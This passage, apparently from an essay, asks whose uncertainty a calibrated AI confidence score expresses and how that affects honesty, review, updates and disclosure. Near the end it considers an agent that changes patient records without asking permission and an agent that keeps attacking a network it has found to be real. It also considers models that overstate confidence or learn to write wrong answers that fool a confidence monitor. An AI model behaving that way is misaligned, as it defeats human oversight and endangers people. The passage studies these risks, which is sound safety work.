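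They fine-tuned models to state confidence using early versions, then tested the resulting scores on later ones. On the selected questions, these scores distinguished correct from incorrect answers less well than scores trained on the later versions, even when the two did about equally well on the full dataset. Agreement among sampled answers, which needs no training, also did worse on the selected questions. For the 8-billion-parameter Marin model on Jeopardy questions, agreement had nearly the same AUROC as the scores trained on the later versions on the full dataset (0.886 against 0.890), but a lower one on the selected questions (0.760 against 0.825).

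Even 0.760 may overstate how closely confidence follows knowledge, because later versions are usually the ones that get a question right. On another dataset, a score that was fixed for each Marin version and higher for later versions reached 0.783 on the selected questions. The two versions also give different answers, so an outsider who knows the subject could often tell which was right.

Training on several versions at once improved the results. Wang and colleagues suggest that many ways of computing confidence fit a single version equally well, but only some depend on what the model knows. It is harder to fit several versions at once with those that don't.

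Confidence can also respond to what a model has just worked out. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. On one set of maths problems, the smaller model's average confidence rose from 0.785 to 0.835 when its answer was right and fell from 0.626 to 0.545 when it was wrong. A fixed record of which topics the model finds hard couldn't produce this pattern, although another model that read the same reasoning might.

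These experiments didn't change a single fact in isolation. A researcher could do this by teaching the pharmacist's model the dose of one drug, or making it forget one, then checking whether its confidence changed on that question but not on similar ones.

### Does it affect decisions?

The reward that Damani and colleagues used is closely connected to decisions. Under the scoring rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one loses $t$, and declining earns nothing, so answering pays if the chance of being right is above $t$. Now suppose that a program lets an answer through only when the stated confidence $q$ is above $t$. Averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, a right answer earns

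$$\int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = q - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2$$

and a wrong one earns $-\tfrac{1}{2}q^2$. Doubling these gives exactly the reward $R$. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives its reward by averaging over thresholds in this way. So the training makes stated confidence a good basis for decisions, but the program makes those decisions and the model might never act on the number itself.

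Models without this training often don't act on the confidence they state. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 10, a model should answer only when it is more than 91% sure. The models still answered almost every question, even when told to use their confidence to decide. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, was −0.688. An outside rule that withheld answers based on the model's stated confidence would have raised it to −0.004.

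When a model declines some questions, its stated confidence can still predict which ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted declining better than it predicted correctness in nearly every combination of model and dataset. Calibration training might weaken this link by making stated confidence match correctness more closely without changing how the model decides whether to answer.

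The closest evidence comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who also gave their models pairs of questions and asked which one they were more likely to answer correctly. Training GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence didn't improve these choices. They conclude that the model learned two separate routines. It may instead have had the same degree of belief all along and learned only a new way to report it.

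None of the three studies in the table ran the penalty test or the functional test. To run the functional test, researchers would need to change the trained-in confidence, for example by steering the activations behind it, and check whether the model then declined or looked things up more often.

### Hidden, in context or in the weights

The same correction could reach the pharmacist in three ways. The company could run the calibrator without showing the model the resulting score, add the score to the conversation before the model answers, or train the model to produce the score.

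| Where the correction is | Can it affect the answer? | Can the model report it? |
|---|---|---|
| In a calibrator the model never sees | No | No |
| In the model's context | Yes, if the model relies on it | Yes, by reading it |
| In the model's weights | Only if it is active when the model answers and the model relies on it | Yes, by generating it |

Storing a correction in weights may not make it the model's own. Jenane and colleagues stored theirs in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a program can switch on and off. If the program switches it on only after the model has answered, the correction can't influence the answer, just as a hidden calibrator couldn't. Yax and colleagues trained adapters that, while switched on, left the models unable to answer questions at all.

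Conversely, a correction can affect an answer without being in the weights. Damani and colleagues mention earlier work by Mielke and others, who trained a model to write responses that depended on a confidence estimate from an external probe. Suppose the pharmacist's model is told that answers like its own are right 70% of the time, and so looks up the dose before replying. It is in much the same position as Anton, the anaesthetist who learned his own reliability from the chef. On the calibrationist view, the correction became Anton's own when he changed his mind because of it, even though the figure came from someone else.

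Being open to bad information doesn't show that an uncertainty belongs to someone else. Someone might object that the model would defer to any number in its context, so it might accept even a 20% that the company pasted in by mistake, and a belief shouldn't be so easy to replace. But a company could also fine-tune the model on wrong scores, and Anton would have believed a different figure if the chef had given him one.

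A better objection is that a pasted score doesn't update itself. If the pharmacist adds that the patient is a child, the score in the context is still 70%, whereas a model with a trained-in correction can compute a new one. The difference is important, but it concerns what the model does with new information. A model could remove this difference without any change to its weights by lowering the pasted 70% for a child and then checking the dose.

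Where a correction is stored therefore seems to matter only through its effects on how the model can use and access it. If two models revised their confidence, declined questions and explained their doubts in the same way, it would be arbitrary to deny that one of them had its own uncertainty just because its correction was kept in a permanent note in its context. Training usually gives a model better access to the corrected number. But a correction from an adapter that runs only after the answer has a weaker claim to be the model's own uncertainty than one from a line in the prompt that makes the model check the dose.

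## Can a model and its calibrator together be honest about uncertainty?

If the pharmacist's 0.70 doesn't belong to the language model, it might belong to a composite system made up of the model, its calibrator and the software that joins them. On this proposal, the composite is 70% confident in B, and the model's raw 0.97 is an intermediate value, like a first impression that a person revises before speaking. The proposal works only if a composite can hold a belief, and philosophers already disagree about what holds a language model's beliefs when there is no calibrator.

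### What would hold the belief?

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the candidates. One is the model itself, meaning its fixed weights. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects this, partly because the weights don't change during a conversation and partly because they behave very differently in different contexts. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman agree that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts everything a model does. A particular computer is no better a candidate, because a provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, on machines that also serve other users.

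Another candidate is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. Chalmers prefers a variant he calls a thread, which continues even if the provider switches models partway through, as long as the new model receives the conversation so far. The branching experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* somewhat supports tying beliefs to conversations, because the same weights reached different probabilities for the same patient after different reasoning. But responses that followed one piece of reasoning still partly predicted those that followed another, so conversations with the same model probably share many beliefs.

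Beckmann and Butlin add a third candidate, the persona, which is a character, such as the helpful assistant, whose traits correspond to directions in the model's activations. If the assistant drifts into another character, one conversation could contain two believers. In a small test, they gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had come to describe itself as conscious, then altered the stored activations of its earlier replies. When asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered one always called itself a language model. How a model describes itself thus depends partly on what it has stored from its own earlier turns.

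The remaining candidate is the deployed product. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a capacity missing from a bare model may appear once developers add software around it. Goldstein and Lederman's interpretationism also allows a product to have beliefs, because it requires only that those beliefs predict what the product does. Suppose the company's software sends every answer with a corrected confidence below 0.80 to a human for checking. Then a confidence of 0.70 correctly predicts that the product will send the pharmacist's question to a human, and 0.97 doesn't. But if the text above the label reads "The answer is definitely B", 0.97 predicts the text better. The product then lacks coherence, which is one of the criteria Chalmers uses to identify what a user is talking to.

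Chalmers also defines a weaker state, the quasi-belief, which a system has whenever someone can interpret its behaviour as belief. In a review of his paper, Congdon quotes his warning that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some. The product could easily have a quasi-belief of 0.70, but that isn't enough to make it honest, because many devices that nobody would call honest could have one too.

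### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers argued in 1998 that objects outside the head can be part of someone's mind. Clark, in *Memento’s Revenge*, retells their main example. Otto has mild Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga does the same from memory. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They set three conditions:

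- The notebook is reliably available, and Otto typically uses it.
- He trusts what it contains more or less automatically.
- He can get at the information easily when he needs it.

By these conditions, a book in someone's home library isn't part of their mind. Nor is Google on a phone, because people don't automatically trust what they find there. The conditions also separate different ways of connecting a calibrator to a model:

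| Calibrator | Does the model use it? | Does the model trust it by default? | Can the model easily reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the label after the answer | No | No | No |
| Available as a tool | Sometimes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Runs before every answer, and the model acts on its score | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A calibrator that only changes the confidence label does not change how the model itself acts. Similarly, if a stranger corrected the addresses Otto gives to other people, Otto himself would still walk to the wrong street.

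Making the calibrator available as a tool may not be enough, because the model may not use it. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) describes software agents that could consult a fast external memory at any time. They wrote up to 17 items to it but read from it only once per task. *The Library Theorem* (2026) similarly holds that an external store doesn't extend what a model can do if the model "already knows" the answer and ignores the store. This is a particular problem for calibrators, because an overconfident model is less likely to check its confidence. The developer would probably have to run the calibrator before every answer.

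The trust condition is also hard to meet. If the model reads the score and reasons, "The tool reports 70%, but this is a common drug, so B is safe," it is treating the score as a colleague's opinion. Clark says that other people usually fail the trust condition because we examine what they tell us before accepting it.

Otto's notebook contained the address before he looked, but even a calibrator that meets all three conditions has no score for a new question until it runs. It is more like the button in another of Clark's examples, which a Tetris player presses to rotate a falling piece instead of imagining the rotation. The calibrator could be part of how the composite forms its confidence, but it doesn't store a belief that the composite already had.

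### Objections to extending the mind

Chalmers, in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, answers five common objections. Each has a counterpart for calibrators:

| Objection to the notebook | Reply | For a calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| It works differently from human memory. | Minds needn't all work as human minds do. | A fitted curve needn't resemble anything in the network. |
| Its marks get their meaning from people. | Stored memories also get theirs from something else, namely conscious states. | The model would need meaningful states of its own. |
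| Being connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it. | The argument depends on what the notebook does for Otto. | Receiving the model's scores isn't enough. |
| It isn't conscious. | Neither are Inga's stored beliefs. | The same reply applies. |
| People would then believe everything on Google. | They don't endorse all of it. | A score that the model disputes doesn't count. |

The reply about meaning is weaker for language models than for people. Clark can accept that the notebook gets its meaning from Otto, because it only has to be linked to states that are meaningful in their own right. But *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that language models lack the intentions that meaning requires. If that is correct, the model, unlike Otto, has no such states, and adding a calibrator won't supply them.

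Another objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Clark replies that we could equally say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. He thinks both descriptions are needlessly complicated, because Otto and Inga use their sources without thinking about them. This reply doesn't cover a model that reasons explicitly about how far to trust its confidence tool. For that model, "it believes that the tool reports 70%" may be the right description.

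Keith Butler objects that the brain always has the final say. Clark answers that this test would also exclude Inga's long-term memory and might shrink her mind to her frontal lobes. Butler's test gives an odd result for a product that blocks low-scoring answers, because the calibrator has more control than the model over which answers are shown.

Chalmers thinks the best objection to the extended mind is that perception and action mark the mind's boundary. Otto has to look at his notebook, whereas Diva, a woman in an example of Clark's, has an external circuit wired into her brain to replace a damaged part that did division. Even leading opponents of the extended mind accept that the circuit is part of her thinking. A calibrator that fed its score directly into the model's activations would resemble Diva's circuit, while one that wrote the score into the conversation would resemble the notebook.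 But a language model's step-by-step reasoning also returns to it partly as text, so if reading text always counted as perception, much of that reasoning would fall outside the model's mind.

### Matching the speaker or matching the facts

Even if a model and its calibrator together can have a confidence, they are honest only if their reports match it. Suppose a model is 95% confident internally on a set of questions but gets only 70% of them right. Reporting 95% would match its internal confidence but mislead people about its accuracy, while reporting 70% would do the reverse. A single number can describe both correctly only if the model's internal confidence changes to match its accuracy.

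Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured how well a model's words match its own state. They split each response into $N$ claims and compare how decisive the wording of each claim is with the model's intrinsic confidence in it:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\text{decisiveness}_n - \text{confidence}_n\right|$$

For a single claim with an intrinsic confidence of 0.95, wording that conveys 0.95 gets a score of 1. If a calibrator softens the wording to convey 0.70, the score falls to 0.75, even though the answer is now better calibrated.

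To estimate intrinsic confidence, Liu and colleagues generate 20 more responses and count how many support the claim, counting each response that doesn't address it as half. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rates how decisively the claim is worded, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.67. Across 16 models and 10 datasets, the models' wording mostly didn't match their confidence, and a general instruction to express uncertainty helped only slightly. Methods designed to match expressed confidence to factual accuracy mostly didn't help and sometimes made the match between wording and intrinsic confidence worse. Prompts that encouraged models to reflect on their confidence improved that match by up to 61%.

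These scores treat agreement among responses as the model's confidence, which is doubtful for models with chat training. Liu and colleagues also report using beam search, which favours the most probable texts, so the share of supporting responses may differ from how often the model would normally make the claim.

A model could also use words of doubt in its own way. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident, people would misread it, but anyone who learned the code could recover its confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each phrase, the researchers averaged the model's intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contained it. They then checked how well that average predicted its confidence in new sentences, from the same task or a different one. The table shows four of the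 models:

| Model | Error, same task | Error, different task | Spread between phrases | Rank correlation across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the phrases' average confidences divided by their mean. Gemini's errors are small partly because all its phrases go with nearly the same confidence. The high rank correlations also overstate the models' performance, because they count the absence of any hedge as a phrase. Without that category, Qwen3-32B's correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Models tend to hedge when they are less confident, but their choice between "probably" and "I think" reveals little about their confidence that holds across tasks.

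In most cases, a model's original hedges are a poor guide to its confidence, so a system that rewrites them isn't usually replacing a faithful report.

### Rewriting the answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that changes the wording of a finished answer to fit an outside score:

1. Several language models supply hedging phrases.
2. Another model inserts each phrase into statements that nobody can verify, so that only the phrase affects how confident they sound.
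3. A panel of models rates the confidence that each statement conveys, and the system stores the range of ratings for each phrase.
4. For a new answer, a calibrator corrects the estimated confidence.
5. The system finds the phrases closest to the corrected score and rewrites the answer with their help.

The pharmacist might then read "I am fairly sure it's B" when the model had written "It's B". *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also gives a rewriting model a list of hedges for a target score, based on human ratings, but aims to match the original model's intrinsic confidence. If a model is 95% confident and 70% accurate, a system that matches accuracy would aim for "fairly sure", while one that matches confidence would aim for "almost certain". A reader who saw only the rewritten answer couldn't tell which kind of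 system had produced it.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme) makes the answer vaguer instead of adding a hedge. The system samples many answers, groups them by meaning and starts with the most common group. It then adds similar groups until they contain a large enough share of the samples, and a language model writes a claim that covers them all. A conformal procedure sets the required share so that the claims meet a chosen accuracy target. If a model most often answers "Los Angeles" when asked for the largest city in the United States, the system might answer "a coastal city" instead, which is true of both Los Angeles and New York.

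The model that writes the claim has to treat the groups as the beliefs of an imaginary agent that makes mistakes. Jiang and colleagues found that without this framing, the model often ignored groups that contained false answers. The claim it writes may therefore summarise beliefs that differ from the model's own.

Vagueness still has an advantage over hedging. If the pharmacist's model outputs "40 mg" and the system changes this to "between 40 and 60 mg", the model's own answer implies the new claim. The system has withheld part of the model's answer without attributing a doubt to the model. Changing the answer to "I am fairly sure it's 40 mg" would attribute a doubt that the model may not have.

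Rewriting an answer also means choosing which version to keep in the conversation. Suppose the pharmacist asks, "Why are you only fairly sure?" If the software kept the original answer, the model has no record of expressing doubt. If it kept the rewritten one, the model will read "fairly sure" as its own earlier words and may invent a reason for them. Beckmann and Butlin's experiment suggests that such a change could affect later replies, although they altered activations instead of text.

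### Who is "I"?

"I am 70% sure" describes the speaker and suggests that they will act with some caution, can say something about their doubt, and will revise the figure if they learn that the patient is a child. "Answers like this are right 70% of the time" describes a track record, which can be true whatever the model's internal state. The pharmacist then has to combine that record with other evidence, as the farmer did with the rain forecast.

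The second sentence is incomplete until someone explains what "like this" means. The answer to the pharmacist's question might belong both to a group of answers with the same raw score, 70% of which were right, and to a smaller group about children's doses, 50% of which were right. Both figures would accurately describe the record. "I am 70% sure" hides the choice of group, because a person who says it is supposed to have already weighed everything they know about the case.

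If the calibrator only changes the label, the second wording is more accurate, because no part of the product has to act as though the chance were 70%. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest another reading of "I" in *The Persona Selection Model*, where users of an AI assistant interact with something like a character in a story that the model writes. A rewriter would then be a second author editing the character's lines. In fiction, that might be enough to make the character less certain. But the first author wrote the rest of the dialogue without knowing about the edit, so the character might express doubt in one sentence and recommend the dose without hesitation in the next.

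### For and against an honest composite

A model and its calibrator can arguably be honest together, as a person can when correcting themselves. Someone who feels 95% sure, remembers being wrong in similar cases and says "about 70%" is honestly reporting their considered judgement, and nobody expects them to report every earlier impression. The composite goes through the same steps, but the model supplies the first impression and the calibrator holds the record of past errors. If beliefs belong to whichever system's behaviour they best help to predict, it shouldn't matter that a company built the two components separately.

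The comparison holds only if the correction determines what the composite does next. A person who said "about 70%" and then injected the drug without checking would seem insincere. The composite would likewise have to send the question for checking, answer follow-up questions with the same doubt and lower its confidence when the evidence changed. In the usual product, the correction changes only the reported confidence, and the original 0.97 still shapes everything else the model writes.

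If we apply Lin and colleagues' standard of honesty for models to the composite, the 0.97 counts as something the composite represents internally but doesn't disclose. A defender can answer that the 0.97 is a discarded first impression, but this claim is hard to maintain while the model still acts on the number.

A composite would have a much better claim to honesty if every part of it acted on the corrected score of 0.70. But its model would then be using that score and could probably report it, so the model might be honest by itself, as it might be after receiving the score in its context or learning it in training. We need to treat the composite as a separate speaker mainly when other software acts on the score and the model doesn't, as when a filter sends low-scoring answers to a human. "The system is 70% confident" is then a reasonable summary of how the product treats the answer, but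 it doesn't imply that any part of the product is sincere.

The honesty at issue may instead belong to the company. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, traces the reference of names in a model's output to the designers' intentions. A similar account fits the label well. The company chose the test questions, fitted the calibrator and decided to show the result to pharmacists, so "70% confident" is most naturally its own claim about its product. Even *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, which denies that models mean anything, accepts that people can gain knowledge from model outputs. The pharmacist could likewise learn from the label without treating the model as a speaker.

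This view covers a kind of dishonesty that the composite view misses. Suppose the company knows that its model gets only 50% of questions about children's doses right, but shows 70% confidence in those answers because that is the model's average accuracy across all questions. The calibrator works as designed, and the product may act on the 70% figure consistently. The company has still misled the pharmacist, because it knew that the average didn't apply to children's doses.

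But the company can also be sincere and wrong because of the model. As *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* notes, deception means knowingly misleading someone. If a model doubted an answer but wrote it in the style that a learned calibrator scores highly, the company would report a misleading number in good faith. We would miss the model's part in this if we treated every claim about confidence as the company's, or if we judged the composite only by whether its statements match the score it acts on.

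## When does the distinction matter for oversight and trust?

Suppose the company's model answers 1,000 questions a day and the staff have time to check 200 of them. They should check the answers most likely to be wrong. Any score that ranks wrong answers below right ones works for this, whether it comes from token probabilities, a probe or a second model. As long as the new questions resemble those on which the company tested the score, the staff don't need to know whose uncertainty it measures.

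### Sorting answers for review

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested an automated version of this job, in which a small model passes some questions to a larger one. They used 250 maths problems from GSM8K and Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. The small model answered each problem ten times, and the semantic entropy of its answers predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.871.

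High semantic entropy might just mean that a problem is hard, but ranking the problems by the number of calculations in the official solution gave an AUROC of only 0.649. On synthetic arithmetic problems, however, semantic entropy did about as well as difficulty. Its AUROC was 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, while multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations gave 0.839 and 0.830. That formula uses nothing from the model, so its score isn't the model's own in any sense. It is still the better choice for sorting arithmetic problems, because it gets similar results without running the model.

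On GSM8K, sending the 56% of problems with the highest entropy to the large model gave 52.8% correct answers, compared with 43.5% when the same number were chosen at random and 48.4% when all were sent. Selecting by entropy beat the large model alone because it kept some correct answers to problems the large model would have got wrong. But generating ten answers to every problem made this method more expensive than always using the large model. With five answers per problem, it was slightly cheaper and almost as accurate.

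An accurate confidence score also helps only if whoever receives the low-confidence questions can answer them better. In a small pilot on obscure facts, both models were wrong on 72% of the questions, so passing questions from one to the other would rarely have helped.

Checking the responses with the lowest Pinocchio scores first modestly reduces the work of human review. Hayes and colleagues estimate that it would bring overall accuracy to 95% after reviewers had checked 79% of the responses. They estimate that checking in random order would require going through all of them, but about 90% should be enough if reviewers correct every error they see, since about 48% of the responses were wrong.

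### When the questions change

A fitted correction records how one model did on one kind of question. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) measured what happens when the kind of question changes. Eight small models estimated the probability that another model's answers were right, on eight tasks that included maths, summaries and code. The researchers fitted corrections on one task and applied them to another, in 448 combinations. The uncorrected estimates had an average squared error of 0.414.

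| Correction | Average change in squared error | Share of cases worse than raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature from another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature from all the other tasks together | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature from 16 marked answers on the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Borrowed corrections helped on average partly because the raw scores were poor. For four newer models with better raw scores, borrowed Platt scaling made the scores worse in 55% of cases. Each test used only 24 questions, so individual results are noisy, but on average, marking a few answers from the new task worked better than borrowing a correction.

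Temperature scaling left the ranking unchanged, so staff who check the lowest scores first would check answers in the same order. Decisions based on a fixed threshold are more sensitive to recalibration. When Afrin and Shihab accepted only answers scored at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the expected loss from these decisions.

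They also prove that unmarked answers can't solve the problem in general. Two new tasks could have answers that all look the same to the calibrator, with 25% right on one task and 75% right on the other. Without marked answers, the calibrator would have to give the same confidence for both, so it would be wrong by at least 0.25 on one of them.

In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), merely putting text in capitals lowered a model's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on ordinary text reduced the error to 0.169, while one fitted on the capitals reduced it to 0.116. The first correction therefore achieved 63% of the second's improvement. The same calculation gives only 38% for a fine-tuned model in the same test.

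Corrections can also fail to transfer between similar datasets. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that one correction based on token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities when moved between maths datasets. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that probes on raw activations were among the best on familiar datasets but lost much of their advantage on new ones. Probes that used simpler summaries, such as the ten highest token probabilities, kept more of their performance.

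### When the model changes

Suppose an update raises the pharmacist's model from 70% to 90% accuracy on these questions but leaves its logits unchanged. The old temperature of 2.35 would still produce a confidence of 0.70. The company would need new marked answers to find that the right temperature was now 1.39.

A learned calibrator can have the same problem. Hayes and colleagues applied Pinocchio to four open-weight models that it hadn't encountered in training. It still ranked their responses well (AUROC 0.810), but its ECE was 0.259. Refitting the scale on 100 marked answers reduced the ECE to 0.076 with Platt scaling and 0.058 with isotonic regression.

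Refitting a recalibration curve can't correct every change between model versions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three models rate the quality of the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, and recalibration can correct an average shift like this. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same rating, and no curve can separate proposals with identical ratings. The study didn't measure confidence, but confidence scores can fail in the same ways.

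Mistral's written comments were still specific to each proposal, but its ratings no longer distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a rating, the number of defects distinguished them at least as well as the previous version's lists had.

Instructions may not restore the old scale either. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of a small set of papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 21% under the same prompt. When both models were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, they accepted 92% and 12%.

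Some signals survive updates. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) found that a probe trained on an early version of a model predicted the final version's success with an AUROC of about 0.75. The paper concludes that the link between activations and correctness doesn't depend on the specific weights. That conclusion is too strong, because both versions came from one training run and another type of probe fell from 0.67 to 0.56. AUROC also can't show whether the probe's scores kept the same scale.

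It is hard to predict which answers an update will spoil. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a signal that would work across tasks and, as its title states, didn't find one. Companies therefore have to test each update. *RADE* (2026) proposes running the old and new versions of a system on saved requests and measuring how often the outcome changes:

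$$D = P\big(g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is what the system does with request $x$, such as answering, declining or asking a human. If 20 of 500 saved requests switch from "ask a human" to "answer", $D$ is 4%. The change may be an improvement, but someone should look at those 20 requests. The measure doesn't detect when the system still answers but gives a different dose, so the company also needs to grade the answers. Zhang and Yang suggest an audit of about 200 calls that checks first whether the scores have collapsed, then whether their order has changed, and finally whether they need recalibrating.

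### An agent that doesn't ask

The distinction matters most directly when the model makes decisions itself. Suppose the pharmacist's model is also an agent that can change doses in patients' records. The company instructs it to ask for permission whenever it is less than 90% sure that a change is right. For one change, its raw score is 0.97, but a supervisor's screen shows the corrected score of 0.70.

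If the agent acts on something like its raw score, it makes the change without asking. The supervisor, who knows the rule and sees 70%, expects it to ask first. Over 1,000 changes with these scores, the agent would make about 300 mistakes and ask about none of them, even though the calibrator would be perfectly accurate.

The company could enforce the rule with software that blocks any change with a corrected score below 0.90 until a pharmacist approves it. The agent's own confidence would then not affect whether those changes went through. But the pharmacist would have to review all 1,000 changes, including the 700 that were right. When Hayes and colleagues simulated a similar rule on test questions, Pinocchio could let through only 27% to 35% of three models' responses if 90% of those let through had to be right. The software also can't make the agent more careful in steps that the software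 doesn't check, such as reading a patient's allergy notes before choosing a dose.

The company could also translate the rule onto the raw scale. With four options, three of them equally unlikely, and a temperature of 2.35, a corrected score of 0.90 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.9987, so the instruction would become "ask unless you are more than 99.87% sure". This works only if the agent acts on its token probabilities, and the experiments with instructed thresholds give little reason to assume that it does. Alternatively, the company could show the agent its corrected score, but the agent might not rely on it. In either case, the company should measure how often the agent asks for permission at each corrected score.

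The same gap could matter when developers test an agent. Suppose testers tell an agent that it is attacking a simulated network, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. The agent finds evidence that its targets are real, gives that evidence little weight and continues the attack.

If a separate program accurately estimated the chance that the targets were real and showed it to an overseer, the overseer might stop the test, but the agent would be no more cautious. Making the agent itself more doubtful might not stop it either, if it would pursue its task whatever the risk.

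### What do people do with a displayed number?

Kapoor and colleagues ran a user study with 181 people, about 20 for each version of the task. In the main versions, participants answered 60 multiple-choice questions with help from Mistral 7B and saw a confidence score beside each of its answers. The score came from asking the model whether its answer was right, from a calibrator trained on answers marked right or wrong, or from a random number generator.

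People who saw the trained calibrator's scores agreed with the model more often when the score was high. Those who saw random scores mostly ignored them. Average accuracy was about the same in all these versions, although the weakest participants seemed to benefit most. The scores had a clearer effect on when people relied on the model than on how accurate people were.

Participants also learned after each question whether the model had been right, so they could quickly discover that random scores were useless. A pharmacist may never learn that an answer was wrong, and so could go on trusting a bad score for much longer.

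Several participants described using a fixed cut-off. One became sceptical below 50%, another investigated below 45%, and a third was comfortable above 40%. For these people, the score itself matters as well as the ranking. If the company's correction lowered every score of 60% to 42%, the second participant would start investigating answers they had previously accepted, even though the ranking hadn't changed.

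The study didn't test whether people treat a confidence score differently when they know a separate program computed it. A user who reads "70% confident" might reasonably expect the model to act cautiously, but we don't know how many users expect this.

### When the user knows more than the model

A calibrated probability is enough for a good decision if the user knows nothing else about the case. Jessica Hullman, in a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that this condition is restrictive. Companies often keep human experts involved because they expect the experts to know things the model doesn't. Hullman cites Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, who showed that calibrated predictions may not allow such an expert to find the best policy.

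To see how this can happen, suppose half the pharmacist's questions at each confidence level are about children, but the pharmacist doesn't give the model the patient's age:

| Displayed confidence | Right for adults | Right for children | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| 60% | 40% | 80% | 60% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, but for children the answers with the lower score are right more often. A pharmacist who trusted the 80% answers more would be wrong to do so for every child, and could not tell this from the displayed scores.

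In less extreme cases, the pharmacist still needs to know which facts the score already reflects, because scores with the same value and calibration can justify different levels of confidence depending on how they were produced. Suppose a patient has kidney disease, which makes the model's dosing answers less reliable. If the 0.70 comes from rescaled logits and the question didn't mention the disease, the pharmacist should be less than 70% sure of the answer. If it comes from a learned calibrator that used the patient's notes and already lowered the score for the disease, the pharmacist would count the disease twice by lowering it again.

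Hullman adds that doctors may have to defend individual decisions, but calibration doesn't show that any one of them was reasonable. Two calibrated predictors can give the same patient different probabilities.

### Is an outside score safer?

An overseer might prefer an external confidence score because it isn't the model's own. A model with a reason to get its answers accepted could overstate its confidence, but it can't directly change a number that a separate program computes.

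The protection this gives depends on what the program uses. If it only rescales the model's stated confidence, the model still controls the input. If a model claimed 99% for every answer, the calibrator couldn't rank the answers by confidence. Pinocchio is harder to influence because it doesn't need the stated confidence. Adding hedges such as "maybe" to responses lowered its average score by only 0.056. But Hayes and colleagues tried only simple changes of wording, and the target model still writes the response that Pinocchio scores.

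Training could make this weakness worse. Hayes and colleagues suggest using Pinocchio to choose training examples for other models. A model trained on high-scoring responses may learn to be right more often, but it may also learn to write wrong answers that score well. A company that uses a score for training should keep checking it against newly marked answers, and preferably use a different score to monitor the model.

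An outside score can miss the same errors the model misses, since different models find many of the same questions hard. It protects better against deliberate overstatement than the model's self-reported confidence does, but an overseer shouldn't treat it as an independent check on the answer without testing how often the score and the model are wrong on the same questions.

### What should a developer disclose?

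The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for models and systems. Under its recitals, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. On that reading, the pharmacist's calibrator and label are parts of the system, although the Act has no specific rules for confidence scores.

The Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations. The provider of a high-risk system has to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used, help users interpret its output, and allow overseers to guard against relying on it too much. So if one firm develops the model and another builds the pharmacist's product, the second firm is the natural one to be responsible for the 0.70. But an update by the first firm could make that number wrong, so the second needs to know which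 version of the model it is using and when that version changes.

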